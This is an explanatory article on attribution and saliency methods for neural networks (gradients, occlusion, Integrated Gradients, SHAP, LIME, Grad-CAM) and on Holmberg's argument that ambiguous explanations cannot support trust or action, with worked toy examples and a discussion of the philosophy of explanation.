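# Benchmarking explanation methods for neural networks: ambiguity, trust and decisions

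## What do saliency and attribution methods compute?

An explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model and one input and returns an account of why the model gave the output it did. For neural networks, this is most often an attribution, a list of numbers measuring how much each feature of the input counted towards the output. If the input is an image, software usually draws the numbers over it as a heatmap, called a saliency map. Developers use saliency maps to look for faults in a model, and papers often present them as grounds for trusting one, in medicine among other fields. Researchers disagree about whether the maps are reliable enough for these uses, and many now work on benchmarks (standard tests) for the explanation methods themselves. A benchmark's design depends on what the methods calculate, and six methods published between 2013 and 2017 still cover much of the practice.

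### Scores, and explanations of scores

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights, which training sets through small corrections on many examples. An image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel as input and outputs one score per class. A last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. An explanation has to be about one of these outputs, either a score or a probability. The probability of "dog" rises if the score for "dog" goes up, but it also rises if the scores for everything else go down. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) therefore preferred the scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they worked with a network that had learned 1,000 classes from 1.2 million photographs.

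Simonyan and colleagues presented both a global and a local explanation. A global explanation concerns the model as a whole, or everything it has learned about a class. They produced one by starting from a blank image and adjusting its pixels until the network gave it a high score for a chosen class. A local explanation concerns one output for one input. Theirs ranked the pixels in a particular photograph by their influence on the score. Attributions in this sense are local, so they cover only a small part of the model's behavior. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, pointed out that features which matter to a model globally may not matter for a given input, and vice versa.

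Saliency and attribution methods explain a model after it has been trained, without changing it. The alternative is to build a model that people can read, such as a decision tree, an example given in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). A deep network is not readable in that way, and altering it to make it more so can reduce its accuracy. Class activation mapping, a forerunner of one of the methods below, required engineers to replace a network's last layers and retrain it. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports a comparison in which the altered network misclassified 33.4% of test images, against 30.4% for the original.

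The model doesn't determine what the explanation should be. Wang and colleagues point out that there is one unknown per feature but only one output to account for, so infinitely many lists of numbers would fit. Every method therefore needs its own definition of what it means for a feature to count towards the output.

A function of two features is enough to show the definitions at work:

f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − x1x2

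Here 1 means "present" and 0 means "absent". The function gives 1 if either feature is present and 0 if both are absent. An example is a dog detector that responds to an ear or a tail. The input to explain is (1, 1), where the ear and tail are both visible and the output is 1.

### Plain gradients

If a model were linear, score = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + b, its weights would serve as the explanation. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the coefficients of that function are the slopes of the score with respect to each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took those slopes, the gradient, as the attribution:

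w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at the image I₀

where S is the score of the chosen class. For a colour image they kept the largest absolute value across the three colour channels of each pixel. The whole map takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses.

The gradient shows which pixels would change the score most if they were altered very slightly. The user chooses which class to explain, whether to use its score or its probability, and whether to keep the sign of the slope or only its size. For the two-feature function, the slopes are ∂f/∂x1 = 1 − x2 and ∂f/∂x2 = 1 − x1. At (1, 1) both slopes are 0, so the attribution is (0, 0).

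### Occlusion

Occlusion dispenses with slopes and removes things. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The attribution of a patch is the drop:

f(x) − f(x with the patch replaced)

One photograph showed a Pomeranian with a ball. When a square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

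The number measures how much the output changes when one part is removed and everything else stays the same. The user must choose the size of the square, the step by which it moves, and the pixel values that fill it. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that uses random pixel values instead of grey. The fill is an example of a reference input, which is the input or set of replacement values that stands for "feature absent". Many papers call this the baseline. A photograph with a grey square in it may also be out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output for it may then mean little.

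If removed features in the example are replaced with 0, removing x1 gives f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0, and removing x2 gives the same, so the attribution is again (0, 0). A square large enough to cover both features would give f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1, so changing only the patch size can change the result from 0 to 1.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, started from a defect in the plain gradient. Consider a function of one variable that climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient gives x no credit, although x is the only thing that could have raised the output. The field calls this saturation. Their remedy was to add up the slopes along the whole way from a reference input x′ to the actual input x, in a straight line:

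IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 (the reference) to 1 (the input). In the saturated case, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in output. The fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees that the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Each attribution is the share of the total change that comes through one feature as all the features move in step from their reference values to their actual ones.

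For the two-feature function with reference (0, 0), the line consists of the points (α, α). The slope with respect to x1 at each point is 1 − α, which integrates to 0.5 as α goes from 0 to 1. The same holds for x2, so Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5).

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the integral, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check that the attributions add up to the change in output. With 20 steps, their summation formula gives 0.475 for each feature in the example, for a total of 0.95 instead of 1.

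Any path from the reference to the input, not only the straight line, yields attributions with the right total, but the split between features depends on the path. If x1 moves from 0 to 1 first and x2 moves afterwards, x1 gets all the credit and the attributions are (1, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues favoured the straight line, arguing that it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to features with interchangeable roles. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give new proofs of uniqueness from four different sets of conditions.

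### Shapley values and SHAP

Another way to remove the favouritism of a single route is to take every order in which the features could arrive and average. That is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. With d features, and v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

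where the sum runs over all sets S that leave i out. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The first is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come before i.

The two inputs in the example can be added in two orders. Adding x1 first contributes f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 1, and adding it second contributes f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 0. The average is 0.5, and by symmetry x2 also gets 0.5. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree here, but they can differ. For the function min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) with reference (0, 0), Sundararajan and colleagues calculated that Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, the smaller input, while the Shapley method gives half to each. They called preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

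Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized Shapley values under the name SHAP. They showed that several existing methods share one form, a constant plus an attribution for each feature present. Within that form, only Shapley values meet all three of the following conditions. The constant and the attributions must add up to the model's output. Features missing from the input must get zero attribution. And if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever other features are present, its attribution must not fall.

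The theorem does not specify v(S), and most models cannot run with a feature missing. SHAP therefore replaces missing features with values from background data and averages the outputs. Suppose the background data for the example contain all four combinations of 0 and 1 equally often. The average output is then 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to divide between the two features, so each gets 0.125 instead of 0.5.

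There are two ways to fill in the features outside S. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the average output over data that match the known features, but they also offered a version that treats the features as independent, which is easier to compute. Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree in general only when the features are independent. Suppose a model returns x1 and ignores x2, and in the data the two are always equal and are 1 half the time. At the input (1, 1), the independent version gives (0.5, 0), while the original definition gives (0.25, 0.25), crediting a feature the model never uses.

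The other difficulty is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs the model's output for all 2ᵈ subsets of the d features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible above 20 features. In practice, users therefore use samples and have to decide how many to take.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, treats the model as a black box and imitates it near one input. The procedure first divides the image into superpixels, patches of adjoining pixels that look alike. It makes many copies of the image, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and runs the model on every copy. Then it fits a linear function g to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. In symbols, it minimises

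Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

where z is an altered copy, z′ the list of superpixels left on in it, D its distance from the original and σ the width of the neighbourhood. A cap K on the number of superpixels in g keeps the result short. The coefficients of g are the attribution, and they describe the simple linear rule that best mimics the model around this input.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Using words instead of superpixels, LIME traced a prediction to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that LIME has limits, since no selection of superpixels can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

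The user chooses the superpixels, the grey, the number of copies, K and σ. In the example, σ has a large effect. Fitting the line to all four on/off combinations, once each and with no cap, gives both features a coefficient of t/(1 + t), where t = exp(−1/σ²). This is 0.49 for a wide neighbourhood, σ = 5, but 0.27 for σ = 1 and 0.02 for σ = 0.5. Changing σ alone can therefore move the result from roughly the Shapley answer to roughly the occlusion answer.

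Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP uses a weighting with no setting to adjust. It forces the linear function to match the model exactly at the full input and at the reference, and its weights on the combinations in between make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. In the example, the constant has to be 0 and the two coefficients have to sum to 1, and the best fit is 0.5 each.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works inside the network. Many image classifiers are convolutional: their layers produce feature maps, small grids in which each cell records how strongly some learned pattern occurs at that place. Selvaraju and colleagues took the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are most specific to classes and the grid still keeps track of position. Write Aᵏ for the k-th feature map, y for the class score and Z for the number of cells in a map. Then

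αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ (summed over all cells i, j)

heatmap = ReLU(Σ αₖ Aᵏ) (summed over all maps k)

The weight αₖ is the average slope of the score with respect to map k. ReLU sets negative values to zero, because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the evidence in favour of the class. The result marks where patterns that raise the score occurred. It is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 for the networks they used. Software then stretches it to the size of the picture.

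The user chooses the class and the layer, and needs no reference input. But the weights are slopes at a single point, so saturation can affect them too, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes in a study of malaria diagnosis. Suppose x1 and x2 are the two cells of a network's only feature map, and f is its score. Both slopes are 0 at (1, 1), so their average is 0 and the heatmap is blank.

### One model, one input, several answers

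The function does not determine the reference, although (0, 0) seemed natural. If the reference is (0, 1) instead, the replacement value of x2 equals its actual value, so switching x2 on or off changes nothing and its Shapley value is 0. Switching x1 on adds f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0 in either order, so its Shapley value is also 0. For Integrated Gradients, the path consists of the points (α, 1), where the slope with respect to x1 is 1 − 1 = 0, and the factor x2 − x′2 is 0, so the attributions are again (0, 0).

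| Method | Attribution at (1, 1), reference (0, 0) | Attribution at (1, 1), reference (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0), uses no reference | (0, 0), uses no reference |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| LIME | between 0 and 0.5 each, depending on σ | (0, 0) |

The methods disagree, but none has made an error. At (1, 1), slightly changing either feature leaves the output unchanged, and so does removing one of them. The output rises by 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the two features are interchangeable. Between (0, 1) and (1, 1) it does not rise. Sarpong and Commey call this "disagreement without error", using as their example a function that needs both features. But someone who sees (0, 0) may wrongly conclude that the model ignores both features, and someone who sees (0.5,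 0.5) may wrongly expect the output to halve if one feature is removed.

A reference is harder to choose for real images. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that gets a score near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image, but concede that an image of pure noise would also meet these criteria. With a black reference, a black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and so gets no credit, even if the model recognises the object by its dark parts. Sarpong and Commey list the average image, a blurred copy and samples from the training data among the alternatives.

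### Which of them people still use

All six methods were still in use in 2026, some far more than others. The best counts come from medical imaging. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies, of which 36 used Grad-CAM, 6 used SHAP and 4 used maps labelled simply as saliency maps. Occlusion, LIME and Integrated Gradients appeared in 2 studies each. SHAP and LIME are more widely used for text. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 8 of the 15 experts interviewed had used SHAP, 7 had used LIME and 6 had used a gradient-based method such as Integrated Gradients.

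Users often keep the software's default settings. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a benchmark that does this, used 100 background samples for SHAP on models other than decision trees, 5,000 altered copies for LIME, and 50 steps from an all-zero reference for Integrated Gradients. With Grad-CAM, the problem has grown since 2016 because many newer classifiers are vision transformers. These models split an image into patches and mix information between all the patches at every layer, so they lack the kind of feature maps the formula requires, and the user must choose a substitute. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, describe six places within a single layer block from which to take one. They examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to such models, and most did not fully specify how they had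 adapted the method.

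## What is the argument that ambiguous explanations cannot support trust or action?

Holmberg (2022), in *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, argued that saliency maps are too ambiguous to build trust in a model or to support action on its output, and that researchers should therefore benchmark the methods behind them. Lars Holmberg, a computer scientist at Malmö University in Sweden, drew on the philosophy of science and on a small study with users. His argument has six steps:

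1. A scientific explanation derives what happened from at least one law.
2. A trained neural network contains no theory or law, only associations built up from examples.
3. An explanation method can therefore supply evidence for a network's decision, but no scientific explanation of it.
4. A person who knows the subject has to interpret that evidence.
5. When people tried this with familiar pictures, the evidence proved vague and open to several readings.
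6. Until the methods become less ambiguous, they cannot justify trust or action.

Philosophers have disputed the claim about laws for decades, and the claim about people rests on one study.

### Where the demand for a law comes from

The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published the deductive-nomological account of explanation in 1948 ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out their conditions. An explanation is an argument with true premises, and a sentence describing the event follows from them by logic. At least one premise must be a law of nature, and the argument must fail without it. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), gave it this form:

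C1, C2, …, Ck (particular facts)
L1, L2, …, Lr (general laws)
therefore E (the event)

Hempel's example is an observation by John Dewey, who took glasses out of hot suds, stood them upside down on a plate and saw soap bubbles grow from under the rims and then shrink back. The particular facts are that the glasses were hot, the air that entered them was cool, and the plate was wet with soapy water. The laws are those of gases and heat exchange. Together, the facts and laws imply that the trapped air would warm and expand, then cool and contract. Hempel called the premises the explanans and the conclusion the explanandum.

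Holmberg adopted this standard because of David Hume's problem of induction, which is that no number of past cases proves that the next one will resemble them. A theory that yields predictions by deduction can at least fail a test, and Holmberg uses this possibility of failure to separate science from pseudoscience. A neural network has no such theory behind it, because it learns its function from pictures and labels alone. As a result, it cannot detect when an input falls outside its subject. A classifier given an object that fits none of its classes still divides its probability among them.

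### Explanandum overlap

How useful the evidence is to a person depends on what Holmberg calls "explanandum overlap". He uses "explanandum" more loosely than Hempel, to mean everything that someone could draw on to answer a why-question. The overlap is large if the person and the model can draw on much the same things, and small if the model has only a fragment of what the person has.

Medical images are his main example of a large overlap. An instrument makes visible something that human senses cannot detect, and the task is to find and name features in the image. The doctor and the model both have the full image. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2023) offered the same idea as a hypothesis, after a review in which the medical papers stood out for trying to match a model's concepts with those of doctors.

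Only a little of what people mean by words such as freedom, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation shows in a photograph. A heatmap over a face could at most show which features the model associates with the word. Holmberg warns that such systems may link facial features to social categories. Designers who try to correct the training data add their own values to it.

The idea is sensible, but Holmberg gives no way to measure overlap. In the medical example, he hopes that models will draw attention to details that experts have overlooked, but an expert has little to check such a detail against. His later dissertation, as described in Malmö University's *When can we trust an AI system?*, comes closer to addressing this problem. A system that sorts batteries for recycling almost as well as a person only has to be useful, because a person can check it, but one that identifies mushrooms better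 than its user also has to be truthful.

### Ten people, animals and hats

For his own study, Holmberg chose pictures with a large overlap, of animals and headgear. He reasoned that the methods should work on well-known objects if anyone is to trust them in harder fields. The model was ResNet50, an image classifier pretrained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. He used four methods for both subjects: Occlusion, Integrated Gradients, Layer Grad-CAM (the ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap at a chosen layer) and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that heatmap by a finer gradient map to bring out detail. For headgear he added Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients.

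The ten participants, aged 20 to 40, were four students from a course on ethics and IT, four other bachelor's students focusing on explainable AI, and two machine-learning researchers. A website showed them one picture at a time with the model's prediction. They called up the methods, ticked those they found useful and added comments. Holmberg interviewed six of them for half an hour each. He told the participants to expect animals or headgear, but not which classes the model had. The methods normally use clashing colour schemes, so he redrew every map in green over a greyed copy of the picture. He also left out negative attributions, which mark evidence against a label, because his team did not find them intuitive.

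The participants judged the model right in 60% of their 64 assessments of animal pictures and 55% of their 115 assessments of headgear. The selection deliberately included hard cases. The table shows each method's share of the ticks.

| Method | Animals: all | Label judged right | Label judged wrong | Headgear: all | Label judged right | Label judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer Grad-CAM | 38% | 45% | 27% | 36% | 38% | 32% |
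| Guided Grad-CAM | 35% | 31% | 42% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Occlusion | 19% | 18% | 19% | 29% | 29% | 31% |
| Integrated Gradients | 7% | 5% | 12% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Gradient SHAP | not used | not used | not used | 3% | 2% | 4% |

The percentages show how participants' ticks were divided among the methods, so Layer Grad-CAM's 38% does not mean that it helped with 38% of the pictures. If participants had found all the methods equally useful, or equally useless, each would have scored 25% for animals and 20% for headgear. Holmberg acknowledges this and concludes only that people preferred some methods to others on these pictures. He also noticed that, for animals, Guided Grad-CAM overtook Layer Grad-CAM when participants thought the label was wrong. But they thought so in only about 26 assessments, so the 15-point gap comes to about four ticks, assuming one tick per assessment. For headgear,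 Layer Grad-CAM stayed ahead.

Participants thought that the two Grad-CAM methods came closest to how a person would approach the task. This is a judgement of plausibility, or how well an explanation matches what a person would expect. It does not show faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Guided Grad-CAM, for example, depends very little on the model's weights.

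The individual cases are more instructive than the percentages. In one, the model labelled a horse "great dane", a breed of large dog. Two participants used the maps to look for reasons and concluded that the model had no class for horses. Holmberg states that ImageNet's 1,000 classes do not include one, but they do include "sorrel", a name for a reddish-brown horse, so the participants' conclusion was at best half right. The highlighted areas are compatible both with a model that lacks a class for horses and with one that has such a class but misclassified the image. Holmberg presents the case as an example of the methods being useful, but it better supports his complaint about ambiguity.

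Another picture showed three mallards on a pond, one male and two female, and the model labelled it "drake". A heatmap can highlight the coloured head or the shape of the tail, but it can't show why the answer concerns only the male. Holmberg attributes this to the system's lack of a clear purpose. Another reason for the answer is that ImageNet has a class for "drake" but none for ducks in general, which a heatmap can't show either. Holmberg suggests linking labels to WordNet, a database that arranges words into kinds and sub-kinds, which would at least let users see that a drake is a duck.

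The model labelled a stormtrooper helmet from *Star Wars* as a "crash helmet", and some participants accepted the label because the highlighted areas resembled one. One reasoned that the helmet probably protects its wearer, but thought "helmet" would fit better. Holmberg also asked participants to sort the visible parts of animals into those necessary for a label, those sufficient for it and those that merely tend to accompany it. Most found this puzzling or even uncomfortable.

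The study offers only anecdotal evidence of ambiguity. Holmberg did not report how often two people drew incompatible conclusions from the same map, and he could not check their conclusions against an independent record of what the model was using. He also did not compare people with and without maps, or measure whether anyone's trust or decisions changed. The study therefore can't support the last step of the argument, that vague evidence gives no basis for trust or action.

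### Does an explanation need a law?

Hempel himself accepted explanations that are not deductions. Suppose John Jones recovers from a streptococcal infection after taking penicillin. No law guarantees this, but if most such patients recover, Hempel allows a statistical explanation:

p(G, F) = r
i is F
therefore, with probability r, i is G

Here F stands for infections treated with penicillin, G for recovery and i for Jones's case. The value of r must be close to 1. On this model, a neural network's statistical origin does not rule out explanation. Holmberg et al.'s *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* acknowledges that it excluded statistical explanation by choice.

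Hempel found an ambiguity in his own model of explanation that also applies to classifiers. If Jones's bacteria resist penicillin, an argument with the same form as the argument that he will recover, and with equally true premises, makes it practically certain that he will not. Hempel's remedy was to use the narrowest relevant class to which the case is known to belong. Similarly, a high accuracy rate supports a label only until someone learns that the picture belongs to a group on which the model does badly. A saliency map can help a person notice this, whether or not it is an explanation.

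Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, went further and argued that even the deductive account fits neural networks. Their example was a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of Holmberg's model, that sorts mammograms into four grades of breast density and agreed with experts on 77% of test images. Its classification of a mammogram follows by deduction from all its weights, the way its parts connect, the numbers that encode the mammogram, and the rule that the most probable class wins.

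It is debatable whether those premises include a law. In Hempel's example, "All members of this school board are bald" is not a law even if it is true, because it does not imply that an outsider would be bald if he joined. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" does imply what would happen to a gas if it were heated. A trained network's function likewise determines what the output would be for any other picture. But the function covers only one network, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether even the narrow generalisations of biology and economics count as laws. Holmberg is not settled on the point either, and in his paper with Davidsson and Linde he treats the trained model as "a law under scrutiny".

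Nobody would learn much from a deduction with millions of premises. Erasmus and colleagues argue that complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, but that it is still an explanation. Prasetya objects in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (2022) that this does not hold on the unificationist account, according to which good explanations cover many facts with few principles.

The deductive account also ignores relevance, which is a more basic problem. In an example from Wesley Salmon, no man who takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones takes them, so he does not become pregnant. The argument is sound and arguably contains a law, but the pills have nothing to do with the outcome. A complete list of a network's weights has the same fault, because it includes the weights that made no difference. People use saliency maps to separate what mattered from what did not, so the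 deductive account is a poor standard for judging them.

Causal accounts handle relevance better. *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) summarises James Woodward's account, on which one feature causes another if, in some background circumstance, intervening on the first would change the second. This account is unusually well suited to neural networks, since anyone who has the model can alter an input, hold everything else fixed and run it again. In the earlier dog detector example, the ear is a cause by Woodward's definition because hiding it changes the output when the tail is already hidden, even though occlusion gave the ear an attribution of 0. Researchers can also intervene on a network's internal parts, and *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends that they use the discovery strategies of the life sciences to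 work out how those parts function together.

Lipton points out in *Making a Difference* that oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. His condition, which Miller quotes in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), is that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. If the question is why the model answered "great dane" rather than "sorrel", four legs and a long body don't explain it, because a sorrel is a horse and has them too. Holmberg's participants had little chance of finding the difference, because they didn't know which other labels were available and the display left out the evidence against the chosen one. Some of the vagueness in his results may therefore come from the set-up, although he is right that an ordinary saliency map does not show what is being contrasted with what.

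*From Observation to Insight* (2026) notes that philosophers have not agreed on an account of scientific explanation. The claim that a network's output has no scientific explanation is true at most on the strictest account considered here, and Erasmus and colleagues make a fair case that it is false even on that account.

### Explaining an output and justifying it

Holmberg's conclusion doesn't depend on the premise about laws. Someone has to interpret a list of attributions whether or not Hempel is right. Holmberg's distinction between using explanations to study a model and using them to justify acting on its output is also sound on any of the accounts.

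Hempel drew a similar distinction between asking what produced an accepted fact and asking for grounds to believe a claim. "Why did the model answer 'great dane'?" is the first kind of question, and "Why should anyone believe that this is a great dane?" is the second. A complete causal account of the network would answer the first question but might provide no evidence about the animal. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising the paper *Against Interpretability*, quotes a comparison with a person who describes how their neurons are firing when asked for the reasons behind an answer.

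Holmberg and colleagues found that it was often unclear which of these was the goal in the nine papers they reviewed. In one experiment, a model classified scenes partly by the objects in them. It classified a picture as a bedroom rather than a stable because the picture contained a person and a bed. This is a good contrastive explanation of the model, and it supports predictions about how the model will classify other pictures. It does not establish that having a bed is what makes a real room a bedroom.

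In another of their examples, a model is trained on pictures that show stop signs only on poles, so it may come to require the pole and miss a sign without one. An accurate explanation of this model does inform action, because it gives a reason not to rely on the model. Holmberg similarly recommends using local methods to falsify a model by finding where it goes wrong. He adds that trust will probably rise if a map highlights the right area for a label that looks correct, but he did not test this, and a rise in trust would not show that the model deserved it.

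Ambiguity also does less harm when someone is studying a model. An engineer who suspects from a map that the pole matters can erase the pole and run the model again. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) accepts roughly this role for attributions, calling them "hypothesis-generating hints" at best unless evidence of causal structure supports them. A driver or a doctor who must act on one output usually has no time for such experiments, and would still need to know whether the output was true.

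Holmberg would therefore have a domain expert start with ordinary tests of the model, checking its labels, its probabilities and the classes it confuses. Occlusion or LIME can then show whether the model responds to the intended part of the picture, and Grad-CAM can show whether it has picked up parts such as ears and horns. He also wants methods that give reasons in terms of concepts people understand, and a benchmark that uses everyday objects. He did not build the benchmark, or propose a fixed set of pictures, a scoring rule or a test of which reading of a map is correct. His main criticism of the methods is their ambiguity, but he never defined the term.

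## What exactly is ambiguous in an explanation?

Holmberg did not define ambiguity. We call an explanation ambiguous if it supports two or more readings of what the model does, and those readings imply different outputs for some input. The difference can have practical consequences, for example when a loan application is refused.

### One explanation, two pieces of advice

Suppose a bank's model refuses an application with two flaws, a high card balance (x1 = 1) and an unpaid bill (x2 = 1). An output of 1 means refusal. The reference input, (0, 0), is an application with neither flaw, which the model approves.

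If either flaw is enough for refusal, the model computes x1 + x2 − x1x2. This is the dog detector's function again, so Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give (0.5, 0.5). If the model refuses only when both flaws are present, it computes

f(x1, x2) = x1x2

For the Shapley value of x1, adding x1 first contributes f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 0 and adding it second contributes f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1, so the average is 0.5. Integrated Gradients integrates the slope with respect to x1, which is x2. At the point (α, α) this slope equals α, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 0.5. By symmetry, x2 also gets 0.5 from both methods, so the explanation is again (0.5, 0.5).

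| | Either flaw is enough | Both flaws are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| LIME, σ = 0.5 | (0.02, 0.02) | (0.98, 0.98) |
| What the applicant must repair | both flaws | either one |

The two models differ in when a flaw contributes to a refusal. If either flaw is enough, the first one added contributes 1 and the second 0. If both are needed, the first contributes 0 and the second 1. Averaging over the orders removes this difference, which is what the applicant needs to know. Occlusion preserves it, but gives (0, 0) both for the model in which either flaw is enough and for a model that refuses everybody.

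The problem also affects features that aren't simply present or absent. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) considered models that multiply d independent features, each with an average of zero. Every feature then gets a Shapley value of f(x)/d, whatever its own value. If two features are 10 and 0.1, their product is 1 and each gets 0.5.

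### Error, noise, uncertainty and gaps

Ambiguity can remain even when every number is exact, as in the loan example. This distinguishes it from error, noise and statistical uncertainty, which more computation or more data can reduce. Error is a departure from the method's own definition, as when Integrated Gradients uses 20 steps and returns 0.475 instead of 0.5. Noise is variation between runs. For example, LIME picks its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same image can differ. Statistical uncertainty is doubt about how close an estimate from limited data is to the true value. A bank could report this uncertainty by giving each attribution as 0.5 ± 0.02, but the applicant still wouldn't know what to fix.

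Incompleteness is harder to separate from ambiguity. All explanations leave things out, which is harmless to people who know what is missing or don't need it. An omission makes an explanation ambiguous when someone needs the missing part and could fill the gap in incompatible ways. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) calls such explanations "leaky", because people can interpret them correctly only if they know the details that the explanations were meant to hide.

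### Necessary, sufficient or ranked first

In the loan example, a high attribution could mean different things. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) defines two of the possible meanings. A feature's value is necessary for an output if changing that value alone changes the output, and sufficient if keeping it fixed preserves the output however the other features change. In the loan example, each flaw is sufficient but not necessary if either one alone is enough for refusal, and necessary but not sufficient if refusal requires both.

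In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) turn both properties into probabilities. Sufficiency is the probability of the output given the feature, and necessity is the probability of the feature given the output. These probabilities distinguish the two models. If all four combinations of flaws are equally common, a high balance has sufficiency 1 and necessity 2/3 in the either-flaw model, and sufficiency 1/2 and necessity 1 in the both-flaws model. Watson and colleagues also prove that a Shapley value is the average amount by which a feature raises the sufficiency of a random set of other features, which few people would guess from a bar chart.

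Many people will read the chart as a ranking of how much each feature matters. Mothilal and colleagues tested this reading on models of income and credit by searching for altered inputs that reversed the model's output. The features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient for that output. On two of the three datasets, changes to the features outside the top three produced more reversals than changes to any of the top three. That comparison is somewhat uneven, since more features lie outside the top three than in it. But in a hospital-admissions model, changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced more reversals than changing its first.

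Correcting a feature with a lower Shapley value can change a prediction more than correcting one with a higher value. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a credit example. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 by itself and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a list of the top two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either delinquency or inquiries. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the ranking can be even worse, placing a feature that is irrelevant to the prediction above a relevant one.

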